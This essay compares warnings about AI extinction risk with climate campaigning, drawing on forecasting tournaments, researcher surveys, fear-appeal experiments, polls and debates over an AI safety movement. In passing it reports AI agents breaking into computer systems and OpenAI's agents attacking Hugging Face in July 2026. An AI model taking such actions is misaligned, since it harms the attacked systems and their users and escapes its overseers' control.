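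When the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants by short-term accuracy, it found no clear pattern in their estimates of long-run risk, so short-term accuracy did not help determine whose view of extinction to believe. A person can predict test scores well and know little about whether an AI system would turn against people. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are a reason to doubt their timing, but they don't show that their 0.38% estimate is too low.

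More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Specialists gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the superforecasters will have made another large mistake about the speed of AI progress.

### How the wording changes the answer

The institute also surveyed the public, and found that people's estimates depended heavily on the form of the question. When it asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was around a million times lower, at less than 1 in 10 million.

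A percentage scale probably encourages people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may then write 1% or 5%, because those are the small numbers that come to mind. Someone who has just read about the chance of dying from lightning has much smaller numbers in mind. Such examples could also have pushed the answers too low, so neither result shows what the public believes.

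An institute employee, commenting on its announcement, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, most of whom had already thought about the risks, and for superforecasters, who use probabilities all the time. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one would matter. If the wording raised specialists' estimates only tenfold, their 3% for AI should be 0.3%. Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

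Each median, including the 0.38% figure, is also the middle of a very wide range of guesses. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero estimate. Seven of 163 participants said the chance was exactly zero, which would mean that no evidence could change their minds.

### What AI researchers say

Larger surveys can show whether the tournament's AI specialists were unusual. AI Impacts, the group whose survey Dietterich declined to answer, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. About 17% of those invited responded to the 2022 survey. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level machine intelligence would eventually lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

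The 2023 edition asked 2,778 respondents about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median probability they gave was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These estimates are a little higher than the 3% in the tournament, but AI Impacts asked about a broader range of outcomes, and some of its questions had no end date. The similarity suggests that the concern among the tournament's specialists was not due only to the effective altruists taking part.

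People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. At one effective altruist meeting on the subject, 59 people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median was 25%. We would expect a difference like that between 5% and 25% if people who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it, though safety researchers would attribute it to having studied the problem longer.

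*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risk. The team, at University College London, surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. The 3% is the share who prioritise the risk, not a probability of extinction or the share who think extinction possible, so it does not contradict the findings above, though it may seem to at first.

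O'Donovan's team asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted their answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity could still write "misinformation", because she sees it every day or considers it more likely. All the respondents could have given extinction a 5% chance without any of them naming it.

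The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted four related concerns separately: alignment and control (4%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is a little more than the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6%. However, not every answer in the added categories was about catastrophe, and nearly nine in ten researchers named something else.

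O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, and for asking about extinction without leaving room for other concerns. They are right that a researcher who builds translation software has no special knowledge of whether humanity will survive. But their own question measures only which worry researchers put first, not how dangerous they think AI is. Anyone deciding whether to regulate advanced AI needs to know both. The two surveys are compatible, and together they suggest that many AI researchers see extinction as a real possibility but think more about other problems.

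Both surveys have a problem with who responded. Only 7.6% of the researchers O'Donovan's team invited started its survey, and about 5% completed it. The team assumes that the respondents were not perfectly representative, but it is hard to say whether they were more or less worried than the rest.

### Do AI researchers exaggerate both benefits and risks?

On balance, AI researchers are less worried about AI than the public is, which suggests that specialists do not always exaggerate the dangers of their own subject. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey the year before. Researchers in companies were also more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much.

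AI researchers may still overrate how important AI is, which would give them reason to expect both more good and more harm from it. Less than 1% of them agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the British public thought it would not have one. O'Donovan's team also describes a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which about 41% of AI scientists expected both large risks and large benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

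On this account, the own-field effect mainly concerns how powerful experts expect the technology to become. O'Donovan's team found some support for this among the researchers they surveyed. About 5% of those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. If specialists overestimate how far AI will advance, they will probably overestimate both its benefits and its dangers. The tournament's early results are a reason not to assume that they do, since AI specialists underestimated progress and superforecasters underestimated it even more.

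### Climate scientists and generalists

No survey has asked climate scientists the same questions about extinction that AI Impacts asks AI researchers. In *Nature*'s survey of IPCC authors, most expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100. That result shows they were pessimistic about governments' promises, but not whether they thought humanity might die out.

Astral Codex Ten points out that the experts and superforecasters in the tournament gave similar forecasts of global warming. They also agreed on other questions where they could extrapolate from past data, but disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. So the large gap over AI may come more from the lack of data than from the character of AI researchers. Climate scientists and superforecasters might well disagree just as much about the chance that warming will destroy civilisation.

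Generalists rank the two dangers differently from the existential-risk experts. In 2025 the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people from universities, business, government and other organisations about risks over the next ten years. Respondents ranked extreme weather as the most severe risk and harmful outcomes of AI fifth. Most of them specialise in neither subject, so an own-field effect can hardly explain their ranking.

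But they were ranking harm over a decade, and their concerns about AI were mostly about lost jobs and military use. Like Stokes, they could put climate change first without disagreeing with Ord about extinction.

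## What experiments show about alarming messages

Surveys of experts record how worried they are, but not how the public responds to their warnings. Campaigners on climate change and AI usually assume that a frightening warning makes people act. Their critics expect it to make people give up, stop listening or neglect a nearer problem. Researchers can test these claims by showing a frightening message to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves. If the group is large enough, any difference probably comes from the message.

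### Fear and the belief that one can act

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by scaring them. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains the extended parallel process model, a leading theory of how such messages work. In this theory, a frightened person has to cope with both the danger and her own fear. If she thinks she can do something useful, she deals with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise, she tries to cope with her fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

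The theory suggests that warnings about AI are harder to give than warnings about the climate. A reader alarmed about the climate can insulate her house or fly less, though the effect will be tiny, while one alarmed about AI can sign a petition or write to a politician but may doubt that either will make any difference.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues tested this theory and several others in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 248 separate samples totalling 27,372 people. They measured each effect as the difference in average score between people who saw a more frightening message and a comparison group, divided by the typical spread of scores. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the more frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group,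 rather than the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

Frightening messages that also assured people they could do something useful had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without this assurance. So the theory is partly right. The assurance roughly doubled the effect, but frightening messages usually worked a little without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

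They also found that very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison (a difference of −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way). Campaigners therefore have little reason to expect that making a warning more extreme will make it more persuasive. Fear appeals worked better when they recommended doing something once (0.43) than when they recommended a lasting habit (0.21). This may help people who warn about AI, since they mostly ask the public for a signature or a vote, while climate campaigners often ask people to change how they eat and travel.

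But most of these experiments were about health, and only 13 samples concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.45. Most of the researchers also didn't check whether their messages had frightened people.

Fear appeals seem to change what people think more than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and in that experiment a frightening flipchart about tetanus persuaded no more people to get vaccinated than a plain one did. Kok and colleagues are even more sceptical. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, they think fear appeals work only in very rare cases.

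### Dire messages and belief in climate change

The experiment people cite most often against alarming climate messages is by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley. They suspected that dire warnings threaten many people's belief that the world is fair and orderly. Climate change will hurt children who did nothing to cause it, so a person who holds this belief strongly may find it easier to doubt climate change than to give up the belief.

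In the first experiment, 97 students filled in a questionnaire on whether they thought the world is just, then read a news article about global warming. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire*, half of the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as new technology for cutting emissions. Blackman (2011), in *From Freakanomics*, reports that the dire article made students who strongly believed the world is just more sceptical about global warming. The hopeful article made students less sceptical whatever they believed about justice.

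Feinberg and Willer then tried to change people's belief in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that they asked 45 people in 15 American cities to unscramble sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half got sentences saying the opposite. All then answered questions about their scepticism. *Apocalypse Soon?*, the 2011 paper on both experiments, concludes that less dire messages could be more effective.

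A sample of 142 people is small for that conclusion. With 97 students in two groups, an experiment can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.57 standard deviations or more, nearly twice the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found. With 45 people, the effect has to be about 0.8. Feinberg and Willer's main result, that the article's effect varied with students' beliefs, takes an even larger sample to establish. Experiments this small tend to overstate the effect when they find a clear result. Feinberg and Willer's explanation is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to justify rewriting every campaign warning.

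### The test in 63 countries

Willer later took part in a much larger experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). Between July 2022 and July 2023, the researchers tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The organisers had merged and narrowed down 36 proposals from behavioural scientists to arrive at these. One of the 11 used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to make people feel bad. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

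Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as higher carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, searching for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The organisers paid to have one real tree planted for each page completed.

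| Outcome | Best average result from any of the 11 methods | Result of the frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | +2.3%, from making climate change feel closer | No average fall |
| Support for climate policies | +2.6%, from writing a letter for a child to read in the future | No average fall, but less support among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share climate information | +12.1%, from the frightening message | +12.1% |
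| Pages of the tree-planting task | No method beat the control group | Fewer pages |

The frightening message was the best of the 11 at getting people to say they would share information, and it worked even on people who mostly doubted climate change. But sharing a post only takes a click, and participants only had to say they would do it. When the task was several minutes of boring work, participants who had read the frightening message did less of it than the control group.

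This may be partly because the methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who have already spent several minutes on a survey may want to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the methods increased tree planting, but the frightening message did not. The researchers also suggest that people who have just read about an enormous disaster may think planting a few trees is pointless, as the theory of fear appeals would predict.

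The results only partly support Feinberg and Willer. The frightening message did not reduce average belief in climate change, but it reduced support for climate policies among people who scored below about 65 out of 100 on belief. Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated these people's original beliefs statistically, because they had not asked about them before showing the messages. They also did not measure belief in a just world, so they could not test Feinberg and Willer's explanation. Most participants already believed in climate change, averaging nearly 86 out of 100, so relatively few were in the group whose policy support fell.

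Campaigners who want people to talk about a danger can therefore expect alarm to help. They should probably avoid it if they need votes from doubters, and shouldn't count on it if they need volunteers for tedious work. Experts are not good at predicting these effects. In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted how well each method would work in the United States. For tree planting, neither group did better than assuming that no method would have any effect. Confident claims that alarm motivates or paralyses people deserve some suspicion, even when a behavioural scientist makes them.

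*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later tournament of the same kind, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental organisations widely promote this method.

### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

Critics of AI warnings worry more about distraction than about despair. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said that a "ghost story" was being used to "hijack attention" from the problem regulators need to solve. The next month Blake Richards and three other AI researchers wrote in the magazine *Noema* that making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority was likely to distract people from "more pressing matters outside of AI", including climate change. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and tend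 to follow each other's lead.

Before the 2023 warnings, some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) already thought that stories about superintelligence might draw people away from the pressing issues of the day. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords later made the same complaint. It called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

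The critics make three claims. Reading about extinction might make people care less about the harm AI already does. It might make them care less about climate change. Warnings about extinction might also take up newspaper space, parliamentary time and research money, even if nobody cares less about anything else.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a weakness in the causal claims behind the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Critics say, for example, that such talk created hype and investment in AI, which then drew attention from those harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk of extinction. The paper accepts that such talk could distract people to some extent if it were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down present harms.

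### What headlines about extinction did

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about AI causing human extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

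Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

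The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, about three of their 69 preregistered hypotheses would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true.

| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
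|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If they affected concern about present harms at all, they mostly increased it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

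The exception is the second experiment's 0.42 drop in how serious people thought present harms would be if they happened. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the true effect probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. So a small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

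One commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants rated each danger separately and could rate all of them highly. A newspaper editor with one front page or a minister with time for one AI bill can't give priority to every danger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments count against a simple kind of distraction in individual readers, but says they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes herself made the narrower claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

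These results also don't show whether AI warnings distract people from climate change, as critics claim. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other societal issues were, but their main results do not include the answers. A better test would make people choose between causes. Researchers could show half of a sample headlines about human extinction from AI, then give everyone the same small sum of money to divide between charities working on the climate, AI's present harms and AI catastrophe. If those who had read the headlines gave less to the climate charity, that would support the critics' claim.

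The evidence on how extinction warnings affected institutions is mixed. None of it comes from experiments, so nobody knows what governments and funders would have done without the warnings. After the warnings of spring 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. But at the British AI summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risks were related to existential risk, and only one covered issues such as democracy and equality.

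### What carries over from climate to AI

A 1974 experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection suggests how audiences for the two subjects might differ. Smart and Fejer tested frightening messages about marijuana and about a drug they had made up. The marijuana warnings had almost no effect on people who did not use it (−0.05) and slightly backfired with those who did (−0.17). The warning about the fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, which would put the average person who read it above about 95% of the comparison group.

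People had already made up their minds about marijuana, but they knew nothing about the fictional drug except what the researchers told them. Climate change is now more like marijuana, because in many countries people's opinions about it follow their politics, and one more warning will change few of them. Fewer people have firm opinions about advanced AI, so warnings about it may have more influence, whether good or bad. However, only 194 people took part in the fictional-drug test, and Hoes and Gilardi found much smaller effects. Their extinction headlines moved people's ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

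That was also in 2024. By autumn 2026, people had read about AI agents breaking into real computer systems, and Trump had dismissed warnings about both AI and climate change. If opinions about AI divide along party lines as opinions about climate did, the climate results will become a better guide to how audiences react to warnings about AI. Those results include the finding that alarming messages can reduce doubters' support for a policy.

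The experiment with the fictional drug also shows that a warning can be very persuasive even when the danger doesn't exist. Feinberg and Willer's students became more doubtful about global warming, which is real. How people react to an alarming message, such as a headline about extinction from AI, is therefore not evidence of whether the alarm is justified.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. The climate and AI experiments measured people's reactions in the same session as the message, but someone who reads five headlines in a survey will read hundreds of others that month. In the fear-appeal meta-analysis, researchers also measured about four fifths of the samples on the day of the message. The effects were no smaller in the 27 samples where researchers waited more than two weeks. But those were different experiments, mostly about personal health, where a doctor or a cigarette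 packet may remind people of the warning.

None of these experiments compared a warning that names a year with the same warning without one, so they can't show whether the twelve-year climate deadline helped or harmed its cause, or whether a dated AI timeline would. They also didn't test whether comparing AI with climate change makes a warning about AI more persuasive, so Hassabis and Chatonsky are guessing about their audience when they make that comparison.

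Researchers could fairly easily test whether comparing AI with climate change makes a warning more effective. They could give everyone the same warning about AI and add a paragraph making the comparison for a random half. To reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 3,100 people, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi had in their first experiment. However, if the comparison persuades one political camp and annoys the other, the average effect may be close to zero. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between its effects on two equally large camps would require about four times as many people, roughly 12,500.

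## Public trust and the lessons of climate campaigning

Some people who warn about AI want to copy the climate movement, which turned a worry among scientists into a cause with millions of supporters. Others point out that climate change also came to divide Republicans and Democrats. Whether copying the climate movement would help depends on whom the public trusts now, why opinion on climate split, and how protest affects a cause.

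### How Americans see the two groups of scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares American adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The data come from the Annenberg survey, which the University of Pennsylvania runs with a nationally representative panel. In November 2023, 1,538 people rated climate scientists. In February 2024 and February 2025, groups of about the same size rated AI scientists and scientists in general.

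Each person responded to 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows seven of the results, and a higher score is always more favourable.

| What people rated | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.83 | 3.65 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.62 | 2.97 | 0.65 |
| Sharing my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 0.64 |
| Being unbiased in their area | 3.31 | 2.79 | 0.52 |
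| Overcoming their biases | 3.08 | 2.77 | 0.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 0.66 |
| Benefiting me | 3.29 | 3.34 | −0.05 |

People thought AI scientists were nearly as competent as climate scientists but trusted them much less. They were most worried that AI scientists cause unintended consequences, which makes sense because AI scientists may be creating a danger rather than just studying one, as climate scientists do. This distrust is mixed news for people who want more caution, because someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless will probably want limits on their work but may also doubt their warnings that everyone could die.

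AI scientists may have scored low for being unbiased because respondents thought they favour their own products, not because respondents thought they exaggerate the danger. Walter and colleagues also asked about AI scientists as a single group, so the results don't show whether people trust Hinton more than they trust a company's engineers.

Politics made much less difference to views of AI scientists than to views of climate scientists. On the same five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025, down from 0.48 a year earlier. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists and 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists.

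Conservatives may think slightly better of AI scientists than of climate scientists, even though climate scientists scored higher on average across all 13 statements, at about 3.3 compared with 3.0. If liberals and conservatives are equally far from each average, liberals would give climate scientists about 3.9 and AI scientists 3.1, while conservatives would give them 2.6 and 2.8. A campaigner who borrows the authority of climate science could therefore lose credibility with conservatives.

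A later survey of 2,519 American adults, conducted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025, had similar results. The university (2026) concluded that AI is "not a polarized issue", although trust in scientists to look after the public's interests differed by party. Nearly half of the respondents thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. But both surveys were conducted before the autumn of 2026, when Trump began to mock warnings about AI and climate change together.

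### What people think could end humanity

In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 American adults which of a list of dangers, "if any, do you think are the most likely to cause human extinction", and let them choose up to three. The results, from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), include these:

| Danger | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
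| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| An asteroid | 22% | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 5% | 11% | 19% |

Twice as many people chose climate change as chose AI, the reverse of Ord's ranking. Democrats and independents account for almost all of this difference, since slightly more Republicans chose AI than climate change. The parties differed by 44 points on climate change but by only 6 on AI, and the 6-point gap could be chance in a poll of this size.

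Respondents to this question could choose only three dangers, so their answers show how they rank the dangers rather than how likely they think each one is. When pollsters ask about one danger at a time, AI and climate change get similar results. In YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, a quarter of Americans said climate change was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The two polls covered different groups, so we can't tell from them which danger worries Americans more.

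Neither party is consistently more concerned about technology. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in this poll, by 46% to 37%.

Few people who hold these beliefs make AI a political priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. About 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but most of them (25% of all voters) did not name AI. The remaining 2% did. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 ÷ 27) named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding alone could explain that difference.

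According to Jain's headline, this means that voters don't care. They may doubt that any politician can do much about it, or call extinction "likely" without having thought about it for long. Their answers may also depend heavily on the wording of the question, as answers did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

Support for regulation is much wider. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll from that spring, 48% of Americans wanted AI to be much more regulated and another 27% somewhat more, while 4% wanted less. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster this, and climate campaigners have long had similar majorities. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found that 68% of Americans think the planet is warming and 16% think it isn't. Even so, one president after another has reversed American climate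 policy.

### When American opinion on climate divided

Climate change did not begin as a partisan issue in the United States. In his 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats were still about equally likely to tell pollsters that warming had begun, but by 2008 Democrats were nearly twice as likely to say so. Walter and colleagues cite work by the sociologists McCright and Dunlap, who studied how the public divided between 2001 and 2010.

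The partisan split over climate change in the United States began after governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, the first treaty to set binding limits on rich countries' emissions. Companies that would have to pay for the cuts funded campaigns against the science. The best-known advocate for action was Al Gore, who ran for president as a Democrat in 2000, so people who already disliked Democrats had a reason to dislike climate action too.

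The school strikes and Extinction Rebellion, the protest group that blocked bridges in London, both began in 2018, after the parties had divided over climate change. Mass protest therefore can't have caused the original division, though it may have hardened it. Climate science was still mostly a quiet matter for experts when the division began, so leaving AI safety to experts may not keep it out of party politics, as some people hope it will.

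If the causes that divided opinion on climate change operate again, opinion on AI will probably divide too once rules become expensive and party leaders take opposite sides. Political money is already in place. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI companies. But the dispute does not yet follow party lines. Trump opposes slowing AI down, while Steve Bannon, his former strategist, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

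### The argument over a mass movement

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, thinks only public pressure can match the industry's money. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its American branch, used to work on environmental policy. He told Transformer that the climate movement learned not to trust industry after oil companies lied about fossil fuels, and that some people in AI safety still treat certain AI companies as the good guys. He also wants to avoid the climate movement's party divisions "at all costs", so he tries to appeal to both parties.

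In 2023, the writer Erik Hoel argued that activism had been the right response to climate change in 1970, even though nobody had a complete plan for solving it, and that AI campaigners should start the same way.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, published in 2026 by a climate campaigner, argues that disasters alone don't change policy. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 shocked people, but then news coverage moved on. The paper borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's theory that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. By this theory, rapid change on AI now lacks only the movement. There are plenty of policy proposals, and there was a crisis in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

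The theory is plausible, but a few disasters chosen to fit it can't establish it. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training in the months after the attack without a mass movement forcing them to. A movement may matter more for getting them to accept limits they can't lift themselves, which they have not done.

Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a popular movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. His main point is that popular movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level, for instance, would now be campaigning for something unworkable. Supporters also could not tell whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

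Leicht expects few people to march about loss of control, so organisers will recruit people who are angry about lost jobs, data centres or billionaires. He expects these larger groups to end up deciding what the movement wants. Politicians may also stop believing that public concern is genuine. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so partly because the opposition looked spontaneous. If wealthy donors had organised the opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured.

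Climate history supports Leicht on the need for a stable goal. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, told Transformer that very different climate groups can work together because they all want to slow warming. They can also measure that warming. AI campaigners have no such shared goal. Hollywood writers who strike over AI-written scripts, for example, may not care about superintelligence. But a numerical target can also make campaigning harder. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, when 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C of warming, climate campaigners had to explain that all was not lost.

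Campaigns for one cause often take on the goals of others. The Green New Deal, which Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2019, combined emissions cuts with guaranteed jobs and health care. The added goals brought in allies on the left and gave Republicans more reasons to oppose it.

Leicht's fear for the experts' credibility has less support. Walter and colleagues found that, after decades of climate protest, Americans' overall view of climate scientists did not differ significantly from their view of scientists in general. Conservatives do think poorly of climate scientists, but they started to doubt climate science years before the largest protests. Americans rate AI scientists, who have never had a mass movement behind them, lower than both climate scientists and scientists in general. Leicht could answer that AI scientists have less trust to lose and should be more careful with it.

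The more immediate danger is that organisers can't control what people do in the movement's name. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people. On 10 April somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words.

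Transformer's article nevertheless argues for a broader movement, on the grounds that organised politics gives angry people something better to do than attack executives. It points out that decades of dire climate warnings have led to few attacks on oil executives. That is somewhat reassuring, but someone who thinks a company will kill everyone within a few years has a stronger motive for violence than someone who thinks a company is making a gradual problem worse.

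Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that the groups that take part will shape them. Leicht prefers small organisations with one narrow cause each, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. His plan limits the damage any one group can do. It may also leave no group campaigning on extinction risk, since one formed to protect children or artists has no particular reason to ask for limits on superintelligence.

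### Do radical protesters help the moderates?

Campaigners often hope that a movement's radicals will make its moderates look reasonable. Social scientists call a movement's most radical groups its radical flank, and their influence on public support for the moderate groups the radical flank effect. The effect can be positive, if people like the moderates better by contrast, or negative, if the radicals make people think worse of the whole movement.

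Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In the climate experiment, everyone first read about an invented group called Climate Action Today, whose demand and tactics varied between participants. Its demand was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second invented group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations.

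Violent tactics made people like the violent group less and the peaceful group slightly more. Average support for the peaceful group, Global Warming Warning, was 73.2 points after people read about the stone-throwers and 69.3 after they read about the marchers, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect was almost exactly the same size in the other experiment, which was about animal rights.

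The extreme demand, an end to fossil fuels within a year, did not have this effect. It reduced support for the group that asked for it and did not significantly change support for Global Warming Warning. A common defence of demands like Yudkowsky's is that a call to shut everything down makes a six-month pause look moderate. The climate experiment counts against this defence, because only the tactics produced such a contrast.

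Simpson and colleagues warn that their method favours a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other and could hardly avoid comparing them. They measured opinions and intentions on the same day and did not observe whether anyone later joined a group or voted differently.

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) later examined a real protest. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for a week. Social Change Lab had learned of the plan in advance and had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more between the surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and much more moderate environmental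 group. Public support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

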